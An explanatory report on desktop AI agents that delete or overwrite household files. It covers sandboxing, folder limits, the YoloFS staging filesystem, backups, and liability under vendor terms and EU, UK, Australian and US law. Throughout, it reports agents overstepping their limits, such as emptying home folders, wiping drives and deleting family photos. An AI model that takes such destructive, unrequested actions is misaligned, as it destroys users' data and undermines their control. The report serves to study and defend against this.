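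It is often better to have the user approve a plan before the work begins. People rejected 39% of plans, so they evidently do read them, and a plan for a Downloads folder can be as short as "sort by type, delete nothing, leave the tax folder alone". Stating the limits also changes what the agent does. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of test scenarios when the prompt didn't state what the user had authorised, and in none of the same scenarios when it did. Limits in the prompt are still only instructions, so they reduce the number of bad actions that reach the classifier but can't replace it.

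Proactive agents need a rule for what to do when nobody answers a request for approval. In Cowork, a scheduled task that needs a tool set to "Always ask" may wait for the user or finish without the tool. If the tool sends messages, both outcomes are safe because no message goes out without approval, though a user who expected one to be sent overnight may be annoyed.

Overwriting is the hardest case to handle by asking the user first. Cowork promises to ask before permanently deleting files, but in the public reports of file damage, agents overwrote or corrupted files more often than they deleted them. An agent that updates a spreadsheet has to overwrite it, and a prompt at every save would bring back approval fatigue. The user can't usefully approve each change in advance and would do better to compare the finished spreadsheet with the old version, if it has been kept.

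## Restricting what the agent can touch and undoing what it did

A user can compare a finished spreadsheet with the old version only if the agent hasn't overwritten the old one. Files generally survive an agent's mistake because the agent had no access to them or because a copy was stored elsewhere. Neither protection requires a person or a second model to recognise a dangerous action in time.

### What each limit protects and costs

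| Limit | What it protects | What stays exposed | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen folders | files outside those folders | everything in them | choosing the folders for each kind of task |
| Read-only access | files, from deletion and overwriting | their contents, which the agent can pass on | the agent can't sort, rename or edit |
| Separate user account | the user's own files, logins and saved passwords | whatever the user shares with that account | moving files between accounts |
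| Virtual machine | the rest of the computer | shared folders, and accounts logged in inside it | memory, disk space and setting it up |
| Spare computer | files on the main computer | accounts logged in on it, shared drives at home | a second computer |
| The maker's cloud | the computer and home network, from code the agent runs | connected folders and accounts | more of the work and data on the maker's servers |

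Limiting the agent to chosen folders is the simplest of these measures, but how much it protects depends on which folders are chosen. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) describes an "agent workspace" for Windows, then in private preview, in which the agent has its own account and can reach a limited set of the user's folders, such as Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures. In most homes, those four folders hold nearly all the files people would mind losing. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11's AI agents will get access*, Microsoft later clarified that agents can't open these folders by default and have to ask. The user can allow access once, allow it always or refuse, but choosing "always" to stop the requests gives up most of the protection.

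Windows also logs the agent's actions in the workspace under the agent's own account, which helps establish who deleted a file but doesn't restore it.

An agent's access can also depend on which part of a product the user opens. Anthropic's *Navigating the Claude desktop app* explains that Cowork works only in the folders the user shares, while Code has full access to the file system and the terminal.

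Cowork's folder limit also has an exception for "computer use", in which Claude operates the screen with clicks and keystrokes. Claude asks before using each application, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that it can then use those applications to open, change or delete files outside the chosen folders. Cowork's rule that Claude must ask before permanently deleting files doesn't apply to computer use either. Anthropic's *Computer use safety* says that Claude is trained to avoid risky operations such as deleting files, but that this safeguard isn't perfect. A user who wants the folder limit to hold needs to keep computer use off.

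Read-only access suits a request such as "find last year's insurance letter". The agent can't damage the letter, though it could still send the contents to somebody.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own disk and operating system. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, when Cowork runs on the user's computer, it runs shell commands inside a Linux virtual machine but reads and writes files in the connected folders on the computer itself. The virtual machine therefore protects the rest of the disk from a badly written command, but the agent can still read and change files in the connected folders.

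Running the agent on a spare computer protects files that are stored only on the main one. It doesn't protect email, because the mail is on the provider's servers and anyone who is logged in can delete or send messages from any machine. Summer Yue's agent ran on a Mac mini, which didn't protect the mail in her account. Nor does a spare computer protect synchronised folders. If the user signs in to OneDrive on it, the family's documents appear there, and deleting one also deletes it from the main computer.

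It is better to give the agent its own email address and forward only the messages it needs. The agent then can't search the main mailbox or use it to reset the user's passwords.

Running the agent in its maker's cloud has similar limits. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Ultra plans, new Cowork tasks now run on the company's servers, even if the user starts them on a desktop computer. Each session gets a temporary environment that can't reach the home network and can reach the user's files only through the Claude Desktop app. Anthropic says, "Isolation limits where Claude's code runs. It doesn't limit what Claude reads or does." An agent in the cloud can still send a bad email or overwrite a file in a connected folder.

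Running Cowork in the cloud also has practical drawbacks. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* notes that very large files may be slower to work with, and that working files disappear after the session unless Claude gives them to the user. In the newest version of the app, users can't choose to run tasks locally. Someone who picked Cowork because it ran commands on their own machine would need another product.

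### Rules on tools and commands

In many of the public reports, a rule on the harness's own file tools didn't cover shell commands. The harness runs its file tools itself, so it can check each location and refuse access, but it passes shell commands to the operating system, which applies the permissions of the user's account.

In *Critical incident*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that the agent had left its project and deleted the Documents folder. Cursor's staff replied that the External-File Protection setting limits only the editing tools, not terminal commands. A user could easily assume from the name that it covers both. Cursor had an additional sandbox on Macs, but in spring 2026 it had no equivalent on Windows, so any command the agent was allowed to run there could access the whole disk with the user's permissions.

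Many harnesses therefore also check the text of commands. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports and compared six harnesses. They counted about 150 default rules in Claude Code, 122 in Copilot and 120 in Codex. More rules help, but checking a command's text can't reveal everything it will do. Many different commands can delete a file, including a short program that never uses the usual deletion command. One command, such as `make clean`, can also do different things in different projects. This problem contributed to 52 of the 290 reports.

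Restricting access to files works better than restricting commands. If the operating system blocks the agent's account from opening the tax folder, the block applies whichever command the agent uses.

The part of an agent that enforces its file rules should also be separate from the part that reads strangers' text. Pirch and colleagues found that none of the four personal agents they examined, including OpenClaw, separated the two. Each enforced its file rules at the same privilege level at which it processed its input, so an attacker who takes over the program can also take over the check. Operating systems have long avoided this by running the check with higher privileges than the programs it restricts. "Wrapper" products such as Nvidia's NemoClaw try to do the same by running an existing agent inside a restricted environment.

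### What a sandbox leaves exposed

A sandbox protects only what is outside it, because the agent must be able to change the files it is working on. If the task is to sort the Downloads folder, a mistaken command can empty that folder without leaving the sandbox.

A tighter sandbox also blocks legitimate commands that need a file outside it, and many harnesses respond by asking whether to rerun the command without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues linked 41 reports to a poor fit between sandbox and task, and found that repeated requests like these lead people to turn the sandbox off. People turn off other restrictions too. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

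Of the six harnesses compared, Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default, with the option to fall back to running without it. Claude Code, Gemini and Copilot offered one that users had to switch on, and OpenCode had none. These settings are from the first half of 2026, and the sandboxes listed were mainly Linux ones, so users on other systems may not have the same protection.

### How YoloFS works

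Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem called YoloFS to protect the files the agent is allowed to change. A filesystem is the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. YoloFS's name refers to "YOLO mode", programmers' slang for letting an agent act without asking.

Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. For example, if an agent on a Linux computer sorts the 214 files in Downloads, the real files stay where they are until the user accepts the new arrangement.

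1. **The agent works on a staged view.** When it edits a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store. When it deletes one, YoloFS marks the file as absent. The agent's next command runs as if these changes were real, but the original files stay where they were.
2. **YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command.** It also gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent sees that a command meant to create a folder also removed 30 photos, it can go back to the previous snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned steps, so the user can review them later.
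3. **It asks before a sensitive access.** If a command tries to open the tax folder, which the user hasn't approved, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the location and the kind of access. The user can allow it, refuse it or set a rule for next time. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses.
4. **The user reviews the result.** At the end, YoloFS lists the net changes. The user can apply them to the real files, throw them all away or leave them staged. The agent can't approve its own changes.

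The third step is necessary because undo can restore a file but can't make the agent forget a password it has read.

Staging would be impractical if it slowed the computer down. Older tools that layer changes over existing files can copy an entire file to rename it, which would make sorting a folder of large videos very slow. YoloFS records only the new location. In tests on a large file, it read and wrote at within about 2% of the speed of an ordinary Linux filesystem. Applying more than 100,000 changed files at the end of a programming job took an extra 3.5 seconds.

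### The tests of YoloFS

The researchers first gave agents 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a tool meant to check code style also deleted source files. Some commands ran a script that the agent could read, while others ran a program supplied without its source code. The agent using YoloFS was Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, and it was not specifically told to look for damage.

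The agent noticed the damage and went back to an earlier snapshot in 8 of the 11 tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage, but the original files were intact because the changes were still staged, and a user could have rejected those changes.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Copilot had the same totals but asked in a different task. Gemini let the damage happen in nine and couldn't run the command in the other two. Codex asked to leave its sandbox in all 11, but the request showed only the command, so the user would have had little reason to refuse.

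All three changes the agent accepted looked like part of the job. In one, a script copied the source folder to another location and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but took it for normal behaviour. The same could happen in household use, where overreach also looks like part of the job. An agent that clears out old photos after a request to "tidy up" may read the list of deletions and find nothing wrong with it, which would leave the final review as the only protection.

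No people took part in the tests. A program answered the agents' questions, and nobody tested whether users would spot a harmful change in the final list. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to find. There were also only 11 tasks. If they were a random sample of such tasks, 8 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%.

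The second test measured how much YoloFS interferes with ordinary work. It used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as reading, moving or deleting a file.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Questions to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of questions Claude Code asked without reducing its success rate, though Codex asked just as rarely. Nearly all of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where the average fell from 0.8 questions to none. Outside the folder, it fell from 1.1 to 0.9. These counts leave out the final review. One review is reasonable after a long session, but a user who reviewed each of these tiny tasks separately would have been interrupted more often than before.

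Reviewing a long list could also bring back approval fatigue. For the Downloads folder, the list might have 214 entries, nearly all of them harmless moves. Showing deletions and overwritten files first would help, since those changes are the most likely to matter.

YoloFS is a research system that anyone can download. It runs on Linux, including the kernel versions used by Ubuntu 24.04 and 26.04, but not on Windows or macOS. It covers only files, so it can't stage an email or a payment.

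### What Windows, macOS and current agents can undo

Claude Code's `/rewind` command returns files to an earlier point in the session. According to Anthropic's documentation, it reverses changes Claude makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands. It therefore couldn't have restored the home folders that agents emptied with `rm -rf`. It usually doesn't reverse edits by helper agents either, and the saved versions are deleted after about 30 days by default. Anthropic says the command doesn't replace version control.

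An undo button may also fail to undo everything. In *"Undo all" does not bring back deleted files* (2025), a Cursor user reported that the button did not restore a deleted file. Another thread, *Where do the deleted files end up?*, gives a workaround that few people would guess. Creating an empty file with the same name in the same folder brings back the file's local history, but only if the editor had saved a version.

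File History on Windows and Time Machine on the Mac keep earlier versions of files on another drive, whichever program changed them. The user has to set them up beforehand, and they save versions at intervals, so they can miss work from the last hour. Unlike YoloFS, they don't hold changes back for review, so the user has to notice the damage and then find the right version.

### What undo can't reverse

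A user can't recall an email once it has reached someone else's server. A bank may return a payment, but that depends on the bank and the recipient. If an agent leaks a password, the user can change it so that the stolen one stops working, but there is no similar fix for a leaked tax return.

Synchronised folders complicate recovery because they copy deletions, though the sync service sometimes keeps the deleted files. The investor Nick Davidov allowed Claude Cowork to remove temporary Office files, and it deleted a folder of family photographs, according to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*. The agent used terminal commands, so the photos weren't in the Trash. iCloud had already copied the deletion, and Davidov had no Time Machine backup. He got tens of thousands of files back because Apple keeps files deleted from iCloud Drive for 30 days.

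He was lucky to notice in time. Someone who opens the family photos twice a year could easily miss a 30-day limit. Synchronisation also copies overwritten files, and because these keep their old names, nobody has a reason to look for them in a list of deleted files. A synchronised folder is therefore useful for recovering files, but a poor substitute for a backup with a long history.

### A setup for a household computer

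The following setup for chores such as sorting a Downloads folder is based on failures described in public reports rather than on a trial with households.

In a simple form of staging, the user copies the Downloads folder, removes from the copy anything private that the agent doesn't need, and lets the agent work only on the copy. The copy should be outside folders synced by OneDrive, iCloud or similar services, so that mistakes don't spread to other devices. It should also contain real files rather than shortcuts or links, which could lead the agent back to the originals.

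A quick check can then catch most serious mistakes. Sorting moves and renames files but doesn't change their contents, so the copy should still have 214 files with the same total size. A lower count means files have gone missing. If the count is right but the total size has changed, the agent has probably overwritten something. An altered file can still be the same size, so important files are worth opening too. The user should replace the original folder only after this check.

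**The user needs a backup that the agent can't reach.** The agent can delete files on a backup drive that is plugged in, so the user should run the backup, check that one file can be restored, and unplug the drive before the agent starts. An online backup that keeps earlier versions also works if the agent doesn't have the login. Data Science in Action's *Losing Your Claude Cowork?* lists Time Machine, File History, a cloud service and copying folders by hand as options. Copying by hand is the weakest if each copy replaces the last, because the user may overwrite a good version with a damaged one.

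Restoring a lot of data takes time. At 100 megabytes a second, a plausible speed for an external hard drive, 700 GB would take

700,000 MB ÷ 100 MB per second = 7,000 seconds,

or just under two hours. Thousands of small files would take longer. Internet providers quote speeds in megabits, which are eight times smaller than megabytes, so downloading the same backup over a 100-megabit connection would take about 15 and a half hours. A household could live with either, but someone with a deadline the next morning would want the drive.

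The backup's age matters as much as its speed. If the user backs up every Sunday and the agent deletes the files on Saturday, nearly a week of work is lost. Backing up just before each large task avoids this.

The user can limit what the agent can reach by creating a second account on the computer, without administrator rights, and installing the agent there. On a normally configured computer, that account can't open the documents or use the browser logins in the user's own account. The copied folder goes in a location that both accounts can open. The user shouldn't sign in to email, shopping or cloud storage from the agent's account.

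The user can test whether the stop button works by giving the agent a slow, harmless job, such as renaming a few hundred copied files one at a time, and stopping it halfway. If file names are still changing a minute later, the button ended the conversation but not the job, as may have happened in the 116 GB deletion in October. The test is worth repeating from every device the user gives orders from.

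How to stop an agent in an emergency depends on where it runs. If it runs on the user's computer, switching the computer off ends any running command, whereas disconnecting the internet only cuts the agent off from a model in the cloud. With Cowork's cloud sessions, closing the Claude Desktop app cuts the agent off from local files, but Anthropic says the session keeps running, so the user must stop the task separately to protect a connected mailbox. Anthropic also says scheduled tasks run while the computer is off, so the user must pause or delete them on the Scheduled page.

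This setup makes the agent much less convenient. An agent in a limited account with one copied folder can't find tax documents in several places and email them to an accountant, the kind of task Microsoft demonstrated in October. People who want that have to give the agent access to the originals and a mailbox, and accept that they may not be able to undo every mistake. The restrictions are much less of a problem for sorting, renaming and summarising files.

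### The guide for non-technical OpenClaw users

Zheng and colleagues wrote their guide for OpenClaw users without a technical background. It gives seven pieces of advice: run the agent with few permissions, check plugins, use a sandbox, back up files and confirm risky actions, protect access keys, limit spending, and be careful with updates. A one-page reference card summarises them, and a downloadable skill changes some of the settings automatically.

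The advice to back up important files just before the agent reorganises them is very good, because it is easy to understand and protects against many kinds of mistake. The spending limit is also well chosen. Users pay in advance for a fixed amount of model use, and the service stops when the money runs out. The company that sells the model enforces this limit, so a confused agent can't get around it.

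Other parts of the guide could give readers too much confidence. It claims that running OpenClaw on a separate device or a cloud virtual machine creates "an effective air gap", but an air gap normally means that a computer has no network connection. OpenClaw usually needs one to receive messages and reach its model, and a separate device does not protect a mailbox that the agent can open.

The reference card also omits the full text's advice to give the agent a dedicated standard account. It says only to use a standard account and never an administrator's, so a reader could follow it by running OpenClaw in their everyday account, where all their documents are.

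For plugins, the guide recommends the official store and an automatic scanner, but it also cites a study of 67,453 skill submissions in which three scanners mostly disagreed. For more than 80% of the skills that one scanner flagged, the other two flagged nothing, and all three agreed on only 0.69% of the flagged skills. Using one scanner is better than using none, but a clean result from it is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

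The intended readers will find it hard to restrict the management interface to their own computer, store keys in environment variables and run a repair command after updates. The companion skill may spare them some of this work, but using it means asking the agent to help set its own limits. Pirch and colleagues concluded from their tests that operating such agents securely requires detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration, which casts doubt on any guide that promises to make it simple.

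Zheng and colleagues say their work demonstrates that non-technical users can help reduce these risks through simple actions, but they report no test with such users. They leave to future research whether people adopt the advice and whether it works. A small trial could settle much of this by giving the card to 30 people who have never used a terminal, having them set up OpenClaw on a test computer, and then checking which folders the agent can open.

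## Who bears the loss

Suppose a mother asks a desktop agent to free up space on the family laptop. It deletes twelve years of photographs, and the family has no backup. A recovery firm charges $900 and restores half of them. The family wants someone else to pay the $900, and perhaps to compensate them for the lost photos.

The family could claim against the company that made the model, the maker of the harness, or the author of a skill the agent was using. If none of them has to pay, the family bears the loss.

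One company makes both the model and the harness in Codex or Claude Cowork, so the user doesn't have to work out which of them failed. OpenClaw is a free open-source project, and the harness, the model and the skill may come from three different parties, who can each blame the others, often with some justification.

### The makers' terms

The user has usually accepted the company's terms before the agent touches a file. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover dots and "related agentic features". They make users responsible for what these agents do on their behalf and for supervising them, which includes setting limits and reviewing their actions. If an agent buys something by mistake, the user has to take it up with the bank or payment provider.

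OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, exclude damages for lost data. They cap the company's total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is more.

Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code and Cowork on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Under the US version, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for "all Actions" and shouldn't rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. This advice is reasonable for a summary, but users can't confirm a deletion until it has happened. The terms cap Anthropic's liability at $100 or six months' fees.

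If the mother pays $20 a month, the most she could get is $240 from OpenAI (12 months of fees) or $120 from Anthropic (6 months). On a free plan, the most would be $100 from either. She could get less, because both companies also exclude the kind of damages she would be claiming.

Anthropic's US terms also require individual users to cover the company's costs if someone else sues over their use of the product. If the photos belonged to the mother's sister and she sued Anthropic, the company could try to make the mother pay its costs. OpenAI requires this only of businesses.

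Google takes a similar position. In a copy of the terms for its coding agent Antigravity, it makes the user "solely responsible" for the agent's actions and for deciding whether it is fit for the job. *CRITICAL BUG* reports that Antigravity erased a user's whole Windows drive on 21 July 2026. To hold Google liable, that user would have to overcome this clause. An automated summary by Terms.Law (2026) gives the liability cap in Google's general terms as $200 or 12 months' fees, though Antigravity's own agreement may differ.

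Office Watch reports that Microsoft's consumer terms make customers responsible for Copilot's "Actions", the automated tasks it carries out at the user's request. The same terms describe Copilot as being for entertainment purposes, but ITPro reports that Microsoft plans to change that wording.

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, as many free programs do. Under this licence, the software comes "as is", and its authors accept no liability for any claim or damages.

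| Terms | Position on the agent's actions | Most a consumer could claim under the terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, outside Europe | the user is responsible | 12 months' fees or $100 |
| OpenAI, Europe | the user is responsible, but OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care | no fixed cap |
| Anthropic, US | the user is responsible | six months' fees or $100 |
| Anthropic, EEA | at the user's own risk, apart from legal rights | six months' fees or €100, with exceptions |
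| Anthropic, UK | the same, but Anthropic answers for foreseeable loss from its breach or negligence | six months' fees or £100, with exceptions |
| OpenClaw | the authors accept no liability | nothing |

(The EEA is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.)

Paying for a better plan raises the cap but doesn't shift the responsibility. Loyal Agents compared the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and found that all four implicitly placed the risk on the user, even on paid plans. Birhane (2026) analysed six AI services from an EU consumer's viewpoint and found new concerns about responsibility and liability in documents that users must accept but generally don't understand well.

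### Rights that the terms can't remove

A family in Europe is in a better position. Under its *Europe Terms of Use*, OpenAI promises "reasonable skill and care", accepts responsibility for loss that it causes by breaking the terms or that was reasonably foreseeable, and lets consumers go to their local courts. The $100 cap appears only in an addendum for business use, so a freelancer could have a much weaker claim for lost client files than for holiday photos lost from the same laptop.

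OpenAI would find it hard to argue that deleted files were unforeseeable, since it tests its models for destructive actions and publishes the scores. According to the OECD's incident monitor, the company had also warned of such risks before the GPT-5.6 deletions. But OpenAI could use those warnings to argue that the family knew the risk and failed to supervise the agent.

Anthropic caps its liability in its European terms. In the EEA version, it doesn't limit liability where doing so would be unlawful, including for breach of the user's right to a service of satisfactory quality and fit for purpose. In the UK version, it gives that assurance about quality and fitness only to paying subscribers. An agent that wipes a photo folder while clearing space is arguably not fit for purpose, so the cap might not apply to the family's claim for the lost photos.

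In British law, section 46 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 also fits this case closely. If a trader's digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care and skill would have prevented the damage, the trader must repair it or pay compensation. It is debatable whether an agent that runs partly on a company's servers counts as "digital content" or as a service.

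### The Australian claim and other attempts

In March 2026, an Australian user of Codex emailed OpenAI's legal department a legal claim over deleted files. His account, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, describes the loss of months of work, including trading software and websites that were his main source of income. The claim was a demand to the company, not a court case, and he doesn't report an outcome.

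He relied on the Australian Consumer Law, which guarantees that products are of acceptable quality and fit for purpose, and bans misleading conduct. A company can't remove these guarantees by contract. The law also treats most people who buy something for up to A$100,000 as consumers, even if they buy it for work, so his professional losses don't automatically rule him out. But a supplier may limit its liability to a remedy such as supplying the service again if people don't ordinarily buy the product for personal or household use, and OpenAI could argue that this applies to Codex.

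His complaint about misleading conduct looks weaker. He points out that OpenAI advertised a sandbox for the Windows app, but he was using full-access mode, which switches the sandbox off. His complaint would be stronger if the app didn't make that clear.

He also asked OpenAI to preserve the records on its servers, since the deletion had destroyed his local logs and chat history. It makes sense for others in his position to do the same, because without a record of the command, a user may be unable to show that the agent deleted anything.

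None of the users in the 2026 deletion cases described earlier reports receiving compensation. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, and Replit's chief executive publicly offered him a refund. A refund returns what the customer paid for the product, which may be far less than the value of the deleted data.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

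Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for certain damage from defective products even if they weren't negligent. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law and makes clear that software is a product. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer. According to a chart from the privacy professionals' association IAPP (2024), the rules also cover software that runs as an online service.

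The change that matters most to the family is that a person can claim for destroyed or corrupted data under the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, provided that the data "are not used for professional purposes". This covers family photographs but not a wedding photographer's portfolio. The directive's preamble also excludes data with a mixed use, such as a folder of photos that a parent also uses to advertise a business.

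The family could claim the recovery firm's bill. The photos that were never recovered are harder to claim for, because the directive guarantees compensation for material loss but leaves emotional loss to national law, and a photo of a dead grandparent may have no market value. If the family could restore everything from a backup at no cost, they would normally have nothing to claim. The rule also doesn't cover a leaked tax return, since EU data protection law deals with leaks.

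The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects OpenClaw's volunteers and hobbyists who write skills. IAPP notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A company that builds OpenClaw into a product it sells becomes responsible for the whole product, including OpenClaw.

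A skill that consists only of written instructions may fall outside the directive, which does not cover mere information. A page on how to file receipts looks more like information than software, even though a program acts on it. If a skill's author is a criminal, the family may have a strong claim but be unable to find anyone to sue.

If someone connects a paid model to OpenClaw, the family could still sue the model's maker, but they would have to show that the model itself was defective. The maker could reply that the model only proposed a command, and that a free harness with no sandbox ran it. Courts haven't settled how to divide liability in such a case.

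### Proving that the agent was defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The family has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

1. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its record of the session.
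2. If the company doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the damage came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that damage.
3. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is so complex, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.
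4. The company can try to disprove whatever the court has presumed.

The result depends on how the photos disappeared. If the mother asked the agent to remove temporary files and it emptied the home folder because of a bad variable, that looks like an obvious malfunction. If she asked it to "get rid of old pictures" and it did, the company has a decent defence, although she could argue that a safe product would have asked first.

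The company can't exclude this liability in its terms. A court may reduce the compensation if the family was also at fault, for instance if someone switched off the permission prompts after a clear warning. A manufacturer can normally also defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, but this would be hard to argue if the company had already measured the fault.

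The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so they don't cover any of the deletions from July to November. A continually updated product has no single obvious release date, so lawyers will probably argue over whether an old app with a new model counts as a new product. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules.

EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to write the directive into national law. The family would sue under its own country's statute. If the country misses the deadline, the family generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though courts should interpret existing national law in line with it where they can. The family should therefore check the national law before relying on these rights.

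### The United States

An American family has no comparable federal right to compensation for deleted data, so it has to start from the contract, including the caps of $240 and $120. Under OpenAI's terms, the family must normally use arbitration, a private alternative to court, unless it opted out within 30 days of opening the account. The terms also ban class actions, in which many users sue together, but allow individual claims in small claims court. That is the sensible place to argue over $900, though the cap still applies there unless the court sets it aside.

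Outside the contract, the family could claim that the company was negligent, meaning it didn't take reasonable care. American courts often reject such claims when the loss is purely financial, and it isn't settled whether a deleted file counts as damaged property. The contract's limits also cover negligence where state law allows it. California, whose law governs OpenAI's terms, doesn't let a company use a contract to avoid liability for fraud or deliberate injury, and its courts generally refuse to enforce a release from liability for gross negligence. One badly formed command is probably not gross negligence, but leaving a known deletion fault unrepaired for months might be.

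Users might also bring product liability claims. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims over the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed. That case concerned a teenager's death, and a court may be less willing to extend the law to cover lost photographs.

American law also has rules for programs it calls "electronic agents". Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, these programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. If the agent had ordered a camera instead of deleting photos, the mother would probably have to pay for it. The Act doesn't settle whether the agent's maker would then owe her anything.

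California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada had suggested something similar to a Canadian tribunal, that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed.

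Under AB 316, the family must still prove its case, and the agent's maker can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that the family was partly to blame. The law applies to users too. If the agent deleted a neighbour's files from a shared drive, the mother couldn't defend herself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own.

### Official warnings

Governments have warned the public about OpenClaw and similar agents. Zheng and colleagues cite an alert from CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response centre, that OpenClaw poses serious security risks. They also cite joint guidance from security authorities in several countries, including Australia, and say it classifies autonomous agent frameworks among the critical attack routes of 2026. In February, the Dutch data protection authority advised people not to use OpenClaw on systems that hold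 sensitive data.

These warnings are useful, but they list precautions for the user and don't oblige anyone to pay for a loss. They could even count against the family if a court decides that a careful person would have followed them, which would be harsh on somebody who had never heard of CNCERT.

### Should users who choose full access bear the loss?

The case against compensation is strongest when the user has turned on full-access mode. She chose to do without the safeguards, and only she knows whether her files exist anywhere else. A backup drive costs less than a data recovery firm. If makers had to pay for every deletion in this mode, they would probably remove it, even for programmers who run agents on disposable machines and don't need the protection.

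But makers decide what full access does, how clearly the app warns about it, and which setting people start with. They also know far more about failure rates, from tests and millions of sessions, than users, who have at most a general warning. And they can fix a fault for everyone, as OpenAI did when it made Codex check the target of a deletion. Users who entered full-access mode by accident, as some Codex users may have, can't have accepted its risks.

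A user who lets an agent act without asking hasn't agreed to everything it might do. Someone who gives a cleaner the house keys agrees to be absent while the cleaner works, but doesn't agree to have the photo albums thrown out. OpenAI conceded this point about the home-folder deletions.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. For a desktop agent, that could be either the family or the maker. The family can make a backup more easily than anyone else, but only the maker can easily stop a cleanup command from emptying a home folder.

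Makers are also better placed to spread the cost. Suppose an agent has 10 million users, and each year one in 100,000 loses $1,000 because of a fault in it. Those 100 losses total $100,000, or one cent per user. If losses were a hundred times as frequent, they would come to a dollar per user. These rates are invented, and the maker would also have to pay for checking false claims, but the arithmetic suggests that compensating ordinary household losses needn't make agents unaffordable. If the true rate is high enough to make them unaffordable, users ought to know that before they install one.

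The fairest arrangement would divide the loss according to its cause and the agent's permission settings. Makers should pay when an agent on its default settings destroys something the user plainly didn't ask it to touch. They have less excuse now that Anthropic has a classifier handle most approvals in Claude Code by default, since a user can hardly review an action she is never shown. In full-access mode, the user should bear the ordinary risk of a misunderstood request, but the maker should still be liable for losses caused by faults it knew about and hadn't fixed.

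Under current terms, the user bears nearly all of the loss in both modes, except where consumer law limits this. This is hard to change for OpenClaw, because volunteers who give a program away can't insure its users. Somebody who chooses it for the family laptop should assume that nobody will compensate them for lost photos.
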